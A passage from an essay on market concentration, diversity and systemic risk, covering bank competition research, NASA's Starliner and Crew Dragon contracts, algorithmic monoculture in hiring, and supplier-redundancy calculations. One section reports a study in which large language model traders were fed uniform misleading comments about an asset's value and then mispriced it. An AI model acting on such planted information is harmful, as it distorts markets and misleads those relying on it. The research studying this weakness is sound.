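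Keeley tested the idea on large American bank holding companies. Companies whose market value was high relative to their assets, a sign of market power, held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors with money at risk thought them safer.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied in 2005 that this reasoning leaves out the borrowers. A bank with little competition charges more for loans, which can lead borrowers to take more risk. Suppose a business borrows $100 million and can choose between a safe project that returns $110 million and a risky one that returns $116 million half the time and nothing otherwise. At 3 per cent interest, the safe project earns the business $7 million and the risky one $6.5 million on average. At 6 per cent, the safe project earns $4 million and the risky one $5 million, so the business chooses the risky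 project and the bank loses its money half the time.

Both effects can operate at once. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010) added that high interest rates also bring in more money from the borrowers who repay, which helps the bank cover losses on the others. In their model, adding competitors to a market with very few banks tends to make banks safer, but beyond some point further competition makes them riskier.

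Comparisons between countries haven't settled the matter, but they do show that concentration and competition need to be measured separately. Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine (2006) studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. They found that banking crises were less likely where a few banks held most of the assets, and also where the rules restricted competition less. Klaus Schaeck, Martin Cihak and Simon Wolfe (2009) measured competition in 45 countries by how closely banks' revenues followed their costs. They too found fewer crises where competition was stronger but, unlike the first study, more crises where concentration was higher.

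Most of this research is about whether competition makes individual banks or whole systems safer, but premise 7 needs evidence that competition makes banks different from one another. Deniz Anginer, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu (2014) came closest to testing that. Using data on publicly traded banks in 63 countries, they measured how closely each bank's default risk moved with that of other banks in its country. The risks moved together less where banks had less power over prices. This is the best support for premise 7 in the banking literature, but it is a correlation, and countries with competitive banks may differ in other ways. Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek (2016) pooled 598 estimates from 31 studies of competition and bank stability and found hardly any relationship on average.

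Airlines provide some evidence from outside banking. Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with higher accident rates, particularly at the smaller carriers. American accident rates nevertheless kept falling after the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, so other safety improvements outweighed any harm from lower profits. In Elliott and colleagues' supply network model, too, new competitors reduce profits, so firms spend less on reliable links.

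### Canada's few banks and America's many

Canada has long had a handful of large banks with branches across the country. None of them failed in the Great Depression, while about 9,000 banks failed in the United States between 1930 and 1933. From 2008 to 2012, another 465 American banks failed and no Canadian bank did. This looks like strong evidence that a few large banks are safer than thousands of small ones.

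However, American banks were small largely because of regulation, not competition. For much of the twentieth century, state and federal laws stopped banks from opening branches in other states, and many states allowed little branching even within their borders. A small-town bank could be the only one for miles and depend entirely on the local harvest. Thousands of these undiversified local monopolies kept national concentration low.

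Canada's banks benefited from spreading their loans across a large country, as the two-bank model would predict. Michael Bordo, Angela Redish and Hugh Rockoff (2015) also credit Canada's single national regulator, which could supervise a few big banks more easily than America's divided authorities could supervise a fragmented system. Government help also mattered. In the 2008 crisis, Canada bought about C$69 billion of insured mortgages from its lenders. Lawrence Kryzanowski and Gordon Roberts argued in 1993 that most of the country's banks had been insolvent at market prices in the 1930s, and that they survived because depositors expected the government to back them.

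The comparison therefore gives good reason to prefer a few diversified banks to thousands of tiny undiversified ones. It is much weaker evidence on whether six similar national banks are safer than, say, 20. Six banks now hold more than nine tenths of Canadian banking assets, so a shock large enough to ruin one of them could well ruin most of the system, and Canada's good record can't show how likely that is.

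### What large firms can afford

Much of what a firm spends on safety doesn't depend on how many customers it has. A test laboratory that costs $10 million a year adds $1 to each customer's annual bill if one firm serves 10 million people, and $10 if ten firms split those customers equally and each runs its own laboratory. Ten laboratories may catch faults that one would miss, but only if they test differently.

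Water supply illustrates how much scale can matter. Maura Allaire, Haowei Wu and Upmanu Lall (2018) examined the records of 17,900 American water systems and found that rural ones, which are usually small, broke health standards considerably more often than urban ones. Nobody competes to supply a town's tap water, so competition can't explain the gap. Differences in money and expertise are a more likely cause, and splitting up a large supplier could spread both more thinly.

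Large firms can afford to make their products safe, but their size doesn't guarantee that they will. When NASA bought spacecraft from a very large company and a much younger one, the large company had more trouble.

### NASA's second spacecraft

After retiring the Space Shuttle in 2011, NASA depended on Russia's Soyuz capsule to carry its astronauts. The price of a Soyuz seat rose from about $21 million to $86 million over the flights NASA bought for 2006 to 2020. In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion to develop and fly two different capsules. NASA wanted "dissimilar redundancy" in case one was late or grounded, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA, Boeing Modify Starliner Contract* (2025).

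NASA soon agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above its fixed prices, to avoid an expected gap in flights and to keep Boeing in the programme as a second supplier. In *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), the NASA Office of Inspector General judged $187 million of this unnecessary. NASA had not used the competition between the two suppliers. It did not invite SpaceX to propose a solution, although SpaceX had previously offered shorter production times.

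SpaceX's Crew Dragon began carrying astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner first did so on 5 June 2024, on a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days. As the capsule approached the International Space Station, five thrusters failed and the crew temporarily could not fully control its movement. Helium was also leaking from the propulsion system. The two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, docked safely, but NASA decided not to bring them home in Starliner and landed it empty in September.

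Wilmore and Williams returned on a Crew Dragon in March 2025, after 286 days in space. Even with a working alternative, the rescue took months, and NASA made room for them by taking two of that Dragon's four astronauts off the flight. The Falcon 9 that launches Dragon was also grounded for part of July 2024, while engineers were still investigating Starliner.

The wish to keep two suppliers may have made Starliner's crewed test flight more dangerous, because a buyer who badly wants a backup has a reason to overlook its faults. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in February 2026 that this wish had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, the agency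 acknowledged that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds" and put the crew at risk.

NASA spent $17 million to bring forward SpaceX flights in place of Starliner's, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. The inspectors also questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing for missions that might never fly. In November 2025 NASA cut its firm order from six Starliner missions to four, which left the contract worth about $3.7 billion. Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on the project, a loss that might have bankrupted a smaller company and left NASA without a second supplier.

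In September 2026 NASA ordered three more missions from SpaceX for $946 million, or about $79 million a seat with four astronauts on each (Wall, 2026, *NASA awards SpaceX $946 million for 3 more astronaut missions*). In 2019 the inspector general estimated $55 million a seat for Dragon and $90 million for Starliner (GeekWire, *NASA watchdog report sharpens SpaceX vs. Boeing spaceship cost debate*). Inflation explains part of the rise, and NASA says the older estimates were too high because they ignored cargo. Still, NASA had no other American craft available when it placed the order.

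In 2014 nobody knew which company would turn out to be the useful one. The inspectors found that NASA had at first been overconfident in Boeing because of its long experience in space. If NASA had chosen a single supplier, it might well have picked Boeing, and its astronauts would probably still be flying on Soyuz. Seen that way, the $2.6 billion contract with SpaceX was a cheap backup.

NASA still wants Starliner and plans an uncrewed test flight in December 2026 or January 2027, then a crewed flight in 2028, only about two years before the International Space Station is due to retire. Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) reports that NASA also has a reason to continue beyond that date, because SpaceX intends to phase out Dragon and Falcon 9 eventually and NASA will need a craft that can reach the commercial stations it hopes will follow.

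### When competition works

Boeing and SpaceX built different capsules because NASA paid for two designs. Competition is more likely to produce diversity when several approaches can be profitable. If customers or regulators reward only one approach, rivals that try anything else will lose money and either copy it or close.

Customers also have to know which suppliers are dependable and be able to switch to them. A supplier that survives when its rivals fail can then win their customers, and that prospect can justify the cost of a backup plant or an independent source of parts. The gain disappears if the government rescues all the firms that fail together. Even without a rescue, some firms' profits are too thin to pay for the precautions beforehand.

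Breaking up a monopoly may give customers a choice, but it doesn't provide the other conditions for diversity. Large buyers can provide some of them by splitting their orders, as NASA did, and by checking that the two suppliers don't depend on the same rocket. Regulators can give firms a reason to differ, for instance through the higher capital requirements that Goodhart and Wagner propose for banks that are more correlated with the rest of the sector. They suggest basing the requirement on how banks rank against one another, so that it wouldn't rise for every bank in a crisis.

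The diversity also has to exist at the point where the failure starts. Another dozen Japanese carmakers would not have helped when the earthquake hit Riken in 2007 if they had also bought their piston rings from Riken. A second plant making those rings, with spare capacity and far enough away to escape the earthquake, could have kept many car factories running.

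## Many users, few AI models

Riken's customers were rivals that bought the same part. Competing employers, banks and traders can now also buy the same judgement, by asking one of a few AI models whom to hire, whether to lend or when to sell. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Such cases are an unusual test of the case for diversity, because a shared algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended.

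### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm. The firms' own rankings are independent, but if both use the algorithm they get the same ranking. They hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

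Suppose there are three applicants, one strong and two equally weak. A firm's own ranking puts the strong applicant first 55 per cent of the time, second 22.5 per cent and last 22.5 per cent. For the algorithm, the figures are 62, 20 and 18 per cent. A firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant is then:

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 42.4% | 40.1% |
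| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.2% | 41.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 41 per cent chance of hiring the strong applicant, down from 42.4 per cent when both made their own rankings. The chance that either of them hires the strong applicant falls from 84.8 to 82 per cent.

The loss comes from the second hire. If the algorithm wrongly ranks a weak applicant first, the second firm, using the same ranking, picks the strong applicant only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent if it used a fresh ranking of its own. The best arrangement is for only one firm to use the algorithm. The strong applicant is then hired 87 per cent of the time, but the other firm would want to use the algorithm too.

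Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this trap can arise whenever two conditions hold. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second choice. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first is less accurate. Under these conditions, however good the firms' own judgement is, there is a more accurate algorithm that both would choose even though it would leave both worse off.

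The losses in their examples are small. In one, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4 per cent. In another, with three firms and four applicants, each firm's average result falls only from about 0.552 to 0.551. Losses also occur only when the algorithm is not much better than the firms' own judgement. In the example above, two firms sharing the algorithm would do better than two firms ranking separately if it put the strong applicant last less than about 15 per cent of the time. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. So an algorithm that is better for each user can be worse for all of them together, but this is no reason to expect that shared algorithms usually do harm.

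### Who gets left out

A more common complaint concerns the applicants. If every employer uses the same algorithm, a person it ranks low may face rejection everywhere. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors have made this the most prominent objection to algorithmic monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that it mostly fails. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

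Their main point is that the number of jobs limits how many people can have one. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A firm whose favourite has taken another job moves down its list, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. Separate algorithms would probably leave out different people, but not necessarily less deserving ones. For example, if each firm has one job and a different favourite, someone every algorithm ranks second will get no job.

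The complaint is harder to answer when it is about groups. One biased algorithm could rank every member of a group at the bottom, and 90 separate algorithms are very unlikely to share that bias. But separate algorithms can shut out a group even if none of them ranks it at the bottom. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the risk depends on which algorithms are available. If each one is extremely biased against some group, sharing any of them guarantees that a group loses out. If none is, sharing one guarantees that no group is shut out completely, while separate algorithms could still shut one out by chance. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in a single algorithm.

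They also doubt that a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless year after year. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants. One firm ranks them A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so the firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again. If both firms had instead used the ranking A, B, C, C would have been left out the first year but hired the next, when the ranking was reversed.

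This reply is convincing where the number of places is fixed, as it roughly is for jobs and college admissions, but weaker where it isn't. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor, and leave medicine and criminal justice to later research. The problem is more serious for a patient who wants a second opinion, because a second hospital that reads the scan with the same model adds little.

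Firms that rank applicants with the same algorithm may all pursue the same few people and end up with unfilled jobs. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) found that firms can avoid much of this loss if they account for that competition rather than just following the ranking.

### The loss of independent information

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that separate algorithms contain more information in total than one algorithm of the same quality. They cite a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which many firms make independent errors. As long as very large errors are rare enough, adding firms makes it almost certain that only the best applicants get jobs. If all the firms share an algorithm, adding firms doesn't reduce its errors.

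Separate algorithms may also try more options. A system that always picks whatever has worked best so far can drop a good option after a few unlucky results and never return to it. If one system would make this mistake 20 per cent of the time, five independent systems would all make it only 0.03 per cent of the time. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, separate systems of this kind are more likely than a shared one to identify the better of two options. Employers have to try different candidates anyway, because they can't all hire the same person, but separate algorithms still did better in simulated hiring.

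As a remedy, they propose an ensemble, a single algorithm built from several. It could, for instance, give each applicant the average of the separate algorithms' scores. In their simulations, the typical error in one score was half as large as the typical variation in quality among applicants. Averaging ten independent scores would reduce that error by about two thirds. The ensemble produced the best hires in every case, with separate algorithms close behind and an ordinary shared algorithm further back. It did best because every decision used all the scores, whereas a firm with its own algorithm used only one.

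Somebody has to keep producing the separate scores, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that this may not be feasible. An ensemble of hiring managers, for example, would need every manager's opinion of every applicant, which would defeat the purpose of automating the work.

They also expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good applicants whom the shared algorithm overlooks. They cite a result by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that, when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the actual outcome is at least half as good as the best possible one. That still allows for the loss of half the value, though the loss can be much smaller in ordinary cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also gives a limit on the loss in this kind of hiring market, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there.

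### From hiring to breakdowns

All of this concerns fairness and information in hiring, and only some of it applies to breakdowns. The reply about exclusion works because one applicant's loss is another's gain. But if a shared hiring service stops working, every firm has to wait and no applicant gains.

The ensemble would solve the problem of lost information and, like a vote among separately written programs, can outweigh a mistake by one of its members. But unless several organisations ran their own copies, it would still be a single point of failure, because a bad update or a break-in could affect everyone who uses it.

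### AI traders in a simulated market

Shared errors may matter more in a financial market than in hiring, because each trade changes the price everybody else sees. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated 100 rounds of trading in a single asset. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and dropped to $90 after two thirds. Some traders were large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These traders received the current price and a rough estimate of the true value. The others were noise traders, simple programs that bought and sold at random. Each simulation used only one AI model, either one of two versions of Anthropic's Claude or a version of Google's Gemini.

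The AI traders were good for the market at first. As they replaced noise traders, the tracking error (the average gap between the price and the true value) shrank. When no noise traders were left, the error was between about $1.30 and $2.10, depending on the model.

The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling them to use a lower figure. With only AI traders in the market, the tracking error was now five to seven times as large as with only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the models on general tests, traded in the right direction 42 per cent of the time. When the comments were mixed and inconsistent, all three models made every trade in the right direction.

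The test was harsh. Noise traders ignore comments, so comments couldn't mislead them, and there were no human traders for comparison. People who read eight unanimous warnings might also have sold. The experiment still shows that traders who improve a market when their information is good can damage it when they all receive the same bad information. No simulation tested whether a mixture of models would have done better.

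### What a second vendor adds

In a separate test, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and true value could explain, then compared the remainder across models. The remainders were correlated, and more strongly between more capable models. Capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than weak models from the same company.

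Correlation limits what an organisation can gain by averaging the answers of several models. If each model's leftover has variance σ², and the average correlation between two models is ρ, the average of N models has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N

Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010, which gives:

| Number of models | Variance, with the measured correlation | Variance, if independent |
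|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

As with backup generators, adding more models helps only up to a limit. A second model removes about a quarter of the variance, and no number of models can remove much more than half.

The leftovers may not be mistakes, though, because the scenarios also varied in recent price trends and analysts' opinions. Capable models may have agreed because they responded sensibly to these differences, while weaker models responded erratically.

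The evidence that it doesn't matter which company made a model is also weak. The seven models appear to come from a list of eight, with two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If so, only three of the 21 pairs were models from the same company, too few to rule out an effect. In the experiments with AI-written code, mixing models did make failures less alike.

Other studies that Ross and colleagues cite are consistent with their main finding. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that they agreed on about 60 per cent of incorrect answers. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that such agreement increases as models become more capable. In simulations at the European Central Bank (ECB), language models were less coordinated than programs that learn by trial and error, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic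 risks linked to AI-driven finance*. This is compatible with the other studies, because the language models could be less coordinated than those programs and still be far from independent.

Ross and colleagues conclude that using more vendors doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures. Their warning is fair for mistakes that all capable models tend to make, but some failures start with one vendor. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated both kinds of failure in a market where AI agents manage many people's savings. When false information reached every vendor's agents, prices fell by about 1.2 per cent if one vendor dominated and 1.3 per cent if there were ten equal vendors. When it reached only one vendor's agents, prices fell by 1.05 per cent if that vendor served 80 per cent of the agents and 0.19 per cent if it served 10 per cent.

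But if each of the ten vendors were compromised once, at different times, the falls would add up to 1.9 per cent, so the benefit again depends on premise 3, that losses are convex.

Having more vendors did almost nothing to prevent mass selling in Kohli's simulated market, because agents from every vendor followed automatic rules that made them sell when prices became volatile. Varying those rules, spreading sales over several days and limiting how much the agents could trade at once reduced the most severe selling by 63 per cent. Kohli took the correlation between models from Ross and colleagues, so the simulation doesn't provide separate evidence of how alike the models are.

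### Wrong answers and missing answers

An AI service can fail by giving no answers or by giving bad ones. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) calls the second problem silent degradation. For example, a model that scores loan applications may become less accurate when the bank starts serving a new kind of customer, or when the vendor changes the model. It still answers every request on time, so a system that checks only for outages will detect no problem, and nobody will see a reason to switch to the backup.

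A second vendor can help expose wrong answers if an organisation asks both models and compares the results. Suppose each model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the second also makes half of the first model's mistakes. If a person checks every disagreement, the organisation will catch half of the first model's mistakes, compared with 95 per cent if the models were independent. That may well be worthwhile, but the organisation has to pay for two models and check about one answer in 20 by hand.

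A second vendor can protect against outages even if its model reasons like the first vendor's, because the two can run in different data centres under different management. If a fifth of each vendor's downtime comes from a cloud service they both use, and the rest comes at different times, a customer who can switch between them avoids four fifths of the downtime.

The second vendor also needs spare capacity. Kohli cites StatCounter figures showing that one provider accounted for 80.5 per cent of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. If it failed and all its users went elsewhere, the other providers would have to handle about five times their normal traffic. Among businesses that build on AI models, the largest provider had 40 per cent of spending in late 2025, so its rivals would need to handle about two thirds more than normal. As in the AWS outage, the backup would mainly help customers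 who had arranged it beforehand.

### What financial authorities have found

Shelby describes how British authorities had already been studying this dependence. In a survey published in November 2024, about three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that reliance on a few suppliers of models and computing infrastructure could create systemic risk. The Financial Conduct Authority raised the same concern about retail finance in January 2026.

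International bodies have focused on both similar behaviour and shared suppliers. In a report on AI for the European Systemic Risk Board, or ESRB (2025), Stephen Cecchetti and colleagues warned that firms using similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, focused on cyberattacks. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, its chair, Bailey (2026), warned the world's largest economies about the risks of the most advanced AI. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the letter urged firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

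The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) listed "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among the factors that increase the risk of disruption. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a study published with the review, looked at banks and asset managers. It found that the same technology can expose firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, an outage would affect both a bank that uses a model to detect fraud and a fund manager that uses the same model for research. Financial firms can also be exposed indirectly, through companies whose businesses AI is changing.

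These findings describe how a failure could spread, but not how likely one is or how much it would cost. Surveys of AI use are hard to compare because they use different definitions and questions, and the ECB study called for better data as well as stronger oversight of critical providers. Until supervisors know which firms use which models, and for what, they will struggle to trace these dependencies, as General Motors struggled to trace its parts after the 2011 earthquake.

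## Measuring diversity and deciding how much to pay for

Even if supervisors knew which firms used which AI models, they would still have to decide whether the firms were different enough and how much it was worth paying for more diversity. Premise 6, that diversity costs less than the loss it avoids, is true of only some purchases, and a few simple calculations show what that depends on.

### Variety, balance and disparity

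Stirling divides diversity into three parts. Variety is how many kinds there are, balance is how even their shares are, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another.

The HHI combines variety and balance but leaves out disparity, so it can rank systems in the wrong order. Stirling, for example, compares an electricity system that draws equally on lignite, brown coal, oil and gas with one that draws equally on coal, nuclear power and renewables. He considers the first less diverse because its fuels are so similar, but its lower HHI (2,500, against about 3,333 for the second) ranks it as more diverse. Lignite and brown coal are usually two names for the same fuel, so even the count of four depends on how the fuels are classified.

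To include disparity, Stirling gives each pair of options a distance, d, multiplies it by the shares of both options, and adds up the results for all the pairs:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Twice D is the average distance between two units of output picked at random. The table below uses invented distances of zero between lignite and brown coal, 0.3 between any other pair of fossil fuels, and 0.9 between any two of coal, nuclear power and renewables.

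| Electricity system | HHI | D |
|---|---|---|
| Lignite, brown coal, oil and gas, 25% each | 2,500 | 0.09 |
| Coal, nuclear and renewables, a third each | 3,333 | 0.30 |
| Coal 90%, nuclear 5%, renewables 5% | 8,150 | 0.08 |

The first and last systems have similar scores, though one lacks disparity and the other lacks balance. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, criticizes Stirling's formula for leaving it unclear how variety and balance should be combined, and measures variety, balance and disparity separately, each on a scale from zero to one. With separate scores, a buyer could at least see which of the three a system lacked.

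Choosing the distances is the harder problem. Analysts can base them on how prices moved together in the past, but Stirling calls the assumptions behind this "sometimes heroic". The right distance also depends on the threat. A coal plant and a nuclear plant that take their cooling water from the same river are very different if the threat is a fuel embargo, but much less so if it is a drought.

### The effective number of suppliers

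A buyer with data on how suppliers' output varies can measure their similarity more directly. If N suppliers are equally variable and every pair has the same correlation, ρ, their average output is as steady as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent suppliers. This is the formula for averaging the answers of several AI models, rearranged. Five suppliers with a correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.3 independent ones, and ten count as 2.7. No number of suppliers can count as more than 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here. Five suppliers with a correlation of 0.1 count as 3.6, so they are better than any number with a correlation of 0.3.

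This measure describes average variation and can badly understate the risk that everything fails at once. Suppose that each of the five suppliers fails in 2 per cent of years, and that the correlation between any two suppliers' failures is 0.3. If they behaved like 2.3 independent suppliers, all of them would fail together about once in 7,000 years. But a buyer who knows only the correlation can't tell whether it comes entirely from one hazard, such as an earthquake, that stops all five about once in 164 years, or from several smaller hazards, none of which stops more than three. Total failure would be more than 40 times as common as the effective number suggests in the first case, but might never happen in the second.

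Joint failures are also too rare to measure easily. With these figures, a given pair of suppliers fails together about once in 160 years, so a buyer would probably have to estimate the correlation from everyday fluctuations, which may have quite different causes from joint failures. For example, two ports might have unrelated delays every week and still close for the same hurricane.

### A purchasing decision

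Suppose a company buys an essential part from one supplier. The supplier fails in 2 per cent of years, and a total failure costs the company $100 million, so its expected loss is $2 million a year. It could instead buy half its parts from each of two suppliers that are equally likely to fail. A tenth of each supplier's failures come from causes that stop both, so β is 0.1 in the beta-factor model. The probabilities for any year are then

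both fail: (0.9 × 0.02)² + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0023

exactly one fails: 2 × (0.02 − 0.0023) ≈ 0.035

The expected loss depends on how the cost rises with the shortage and on how much the surviving supplier can produce:

| What the survivor can supply | Expected yearly loss if cost is proportional to the share lost | Expected yearly loss if cost rises with the square of the share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual half | $2.00 million | $1.12 million |
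| Three quarters of the total | $1.12 million | $0.45 million |
| The whole total | $0.23 million | $0.23 million |

If the cost of an outage is proportional to the supply lost and the remaining supplier has no spare capacity, the second supplier saves nothing. If the cost rises with the square of the supply lost, the second supplier saves about $0.9 million a year. If the remaining supplier can cover the whole load, the saving is about $1.8 million a year under either cost assumption.

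Spare capacity can therefore matter as much as the second supplier. When the cost rises with the square, half of the $1.8 million saving comes from splitting the order and half from the spare capacity. When the cost is proportional, the entire saving depends on spare capacity. A company that splits its order between two factories already at full capacity may get very little for its money.

Suppose a second supplier adds $1 million a year to the company's costs through lost volume discounts, extra inspections and payments for spare capacity. The extra cost is worth paying if one supplier can meet all the company's needs when the other fails. If the company pays the same amount but gets no spare capacity, it loses money on average, even with the convex loss. So the number of suppliers isn't enough to decide whether premise 6 holds.

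Once either supplier can cover the whole load, most of the remaining loss comes from shared causes. A third supplier of the same kind would save only about $30,000 a year. Halving β, for instance by choosing a second supplier outside the first one's flood plain, would save nearly $100,000.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The company probably doesn't know that its supplier fails in 2 per cent of years. With full spare capacity, paying $1 million a year for the second supplier is worthwhile only if each supplier fails more often than about once in 90 years. Two decades of experience wouldn't show whether they do, because a supplier that fails once in 50 years on average has a 67 per cent chance of going 20 years without a failure, and one that fails once in 100 years has an 82 per cent chance.

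Stirling thinks diversity is especially useful in this situation. Stirling's *Diversity and ignorance in electricity supply investment* is subtitled "addressing the solution rather than the problem". A country can benefit from a second source of electricity without knowing whether a strike, an embargo or a design fault will interrupt its main one. The second source only needs to differ from the first in whatever way turns out to matter.

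Stirling's later work expresses the trade-off as a formula. The value of a mix is the average performance of its options plus δ × D, where δ is the weight a person gives to diversity. Suppose power source A costs $50 per megawatt-hour, source B costs $60, and they are otherwise equally good. The best share for B is then

½ × (1 − 10 / (δd))

or zero if δd is less than 10. If δd is 20, the country should get a quarter of its electricity from B, which raises the average cost by $2.50 per megawatt-hour. If B were only half as different from A, δd would be 10 and B wouldn't be worth buying at all.

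The obvious objection is that this can justify any expense. No experiment can show what δ should be, so supporters of a costly power station can always choose a value high enough to make it look worthwhile. Stirling recognises the danger. *Multicriteria diversity analysis* (Stirling, 2010) criticises "special pleading" in energy policy, and in the 2007 paper he notes that people often praise a single option as diverse, although only a mix can be. He proposes working out the best mix for many values of δ and for different people's judgements. That makes the assumptions easier to debate, but it doesn't tell a government how much to spend.

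In a 2018 policy brief for the American think tank R Street, Devin Hartman found little evidence that a diverse electricity supply makes markets perform better. Hartman argued that government efforts to promote diversity usually make markets perform worse, and preferred to give companies better incentives to manage risk. The lack of evidence is not decisive, because a precaution against rare failures may show no benefit for decades. But the burden of proof should still be on anyone who wants customers to pay for diversity.

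One way to limit the expense is to calculate how often failures would have to happen to justify it. At $10 million a year, the second supplier in the example would be worth buying only if each supplier failed about once every eight years. A supplier that unreliable would have only a 7 per cent chance of going 20 years without a failure, so a clean record of that length would be good evidence against paying so much. Not knowing the failure rate may justify paying $1 million a year, but it doesn't justify every price. This test is much less useful for disasters so rare that even a long clean record is weak evidence of how often they happen.

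### Stocks, repairs and switching

Ignorance is also a reason to buy other precautions that work against many kinds of failure. Cooper, advising electricity regulators, recommends buying time, keeping options open with small assets that can be added quickly, monitoring conditions and taking out insurance where possible. Cooper still calls diversity "the best insurance", but whether it is depends on its price relative to those of the other precautions.

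Suppose that the failure in the purchasing example lasts ten weeks and costs $10 million a week, in proportion to the shortage. Starting from a single supplier, the company could choose any of these:

| Precaution | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| Keep four weeks of stock | $0.8 million |
| Shorten repairs from ten weeks to six | $0.8 million |
| Prepare to switch within four weeks to a rival with enough spare capacity | $1.1 million |
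| Halve the supplier's chance of failing | $1.0 million |
| Buy from two suppliers, either of which can immediately cover the whole load | $1.8 million |

The second supplier saves the most but isn't necessarily the best value. If a week's supply costs $1 million and storage and financing cost 10 per cent of that a year, four weeks of stock costs only $0.4 million a year to hold. Stock also helps when a single event, such as a flood, stops both suppliers, as long as it doesn't hit the warehouse too.

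Stocks and a second supplier can be worth more together than separately. Suppose the company splits its order equally between two suppliers and, when one fails, the other needs four weeks to double its output. A stock of two weeks' total supply would cover the missing half for those four weeks. The stock would save about $0.75 million a year, compared with $0.4 million if the company had only one supplier.

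When a service can't be stockpiled, resilience depends more on quick recovery. Shelby explains that British financial regulators require firms to decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate, and to stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. A bank can meet this requirement in whichever way is cheapest, whether that is paying for a second provider, practising restoring the service from backups or having staff do the work by hand for a while.

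Portability, the ability to move to another supplier without rebuilding everything, can be cheaper than using two suppliers all the time because the customer pays mainly for preparation. The criteria in EU rules for how easily a technology provider could be replaced include the cost of moving data and computing work and the number of providers and alternatives (reproduced by Springlex, 2024). But if thousands of customers plan to move to the same supplier, it may not have room for them all.

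Managers who choose suppliers don't seem to think that having more of them is automatically safer. Diana Burley and Rhea Siers studied the views of 15 senior technology, security and programme leaders, and discussed the results with Stephanie Pell in a Brookings podcast (Pell, Burley and Siers, 2026, *The guiding objective for addressing cyber risk*). The leaders said that counting vendors gives an incomplete picture of risk. One had "no way of knowing my impact radius" because they couldn't see their suppliers' own suppliers. Siers also described a "Frankenstein effect", in which combining products from different vendors leaves gaps in security. The opinions of 15 people can't show which arrangement fails least, but they suggest that the calculation should include the cost of managing extra suppliers.

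Siers recommends writing data portability into contracts, although the industry hasn't settled what that should involve. She also cites France, which is moving a large collection of health data from Microsoft to the French provider Scaleway. This may reduce the country's dependence on American companies, but the data will still be with a single supplier.

### Supervising critical suppliers

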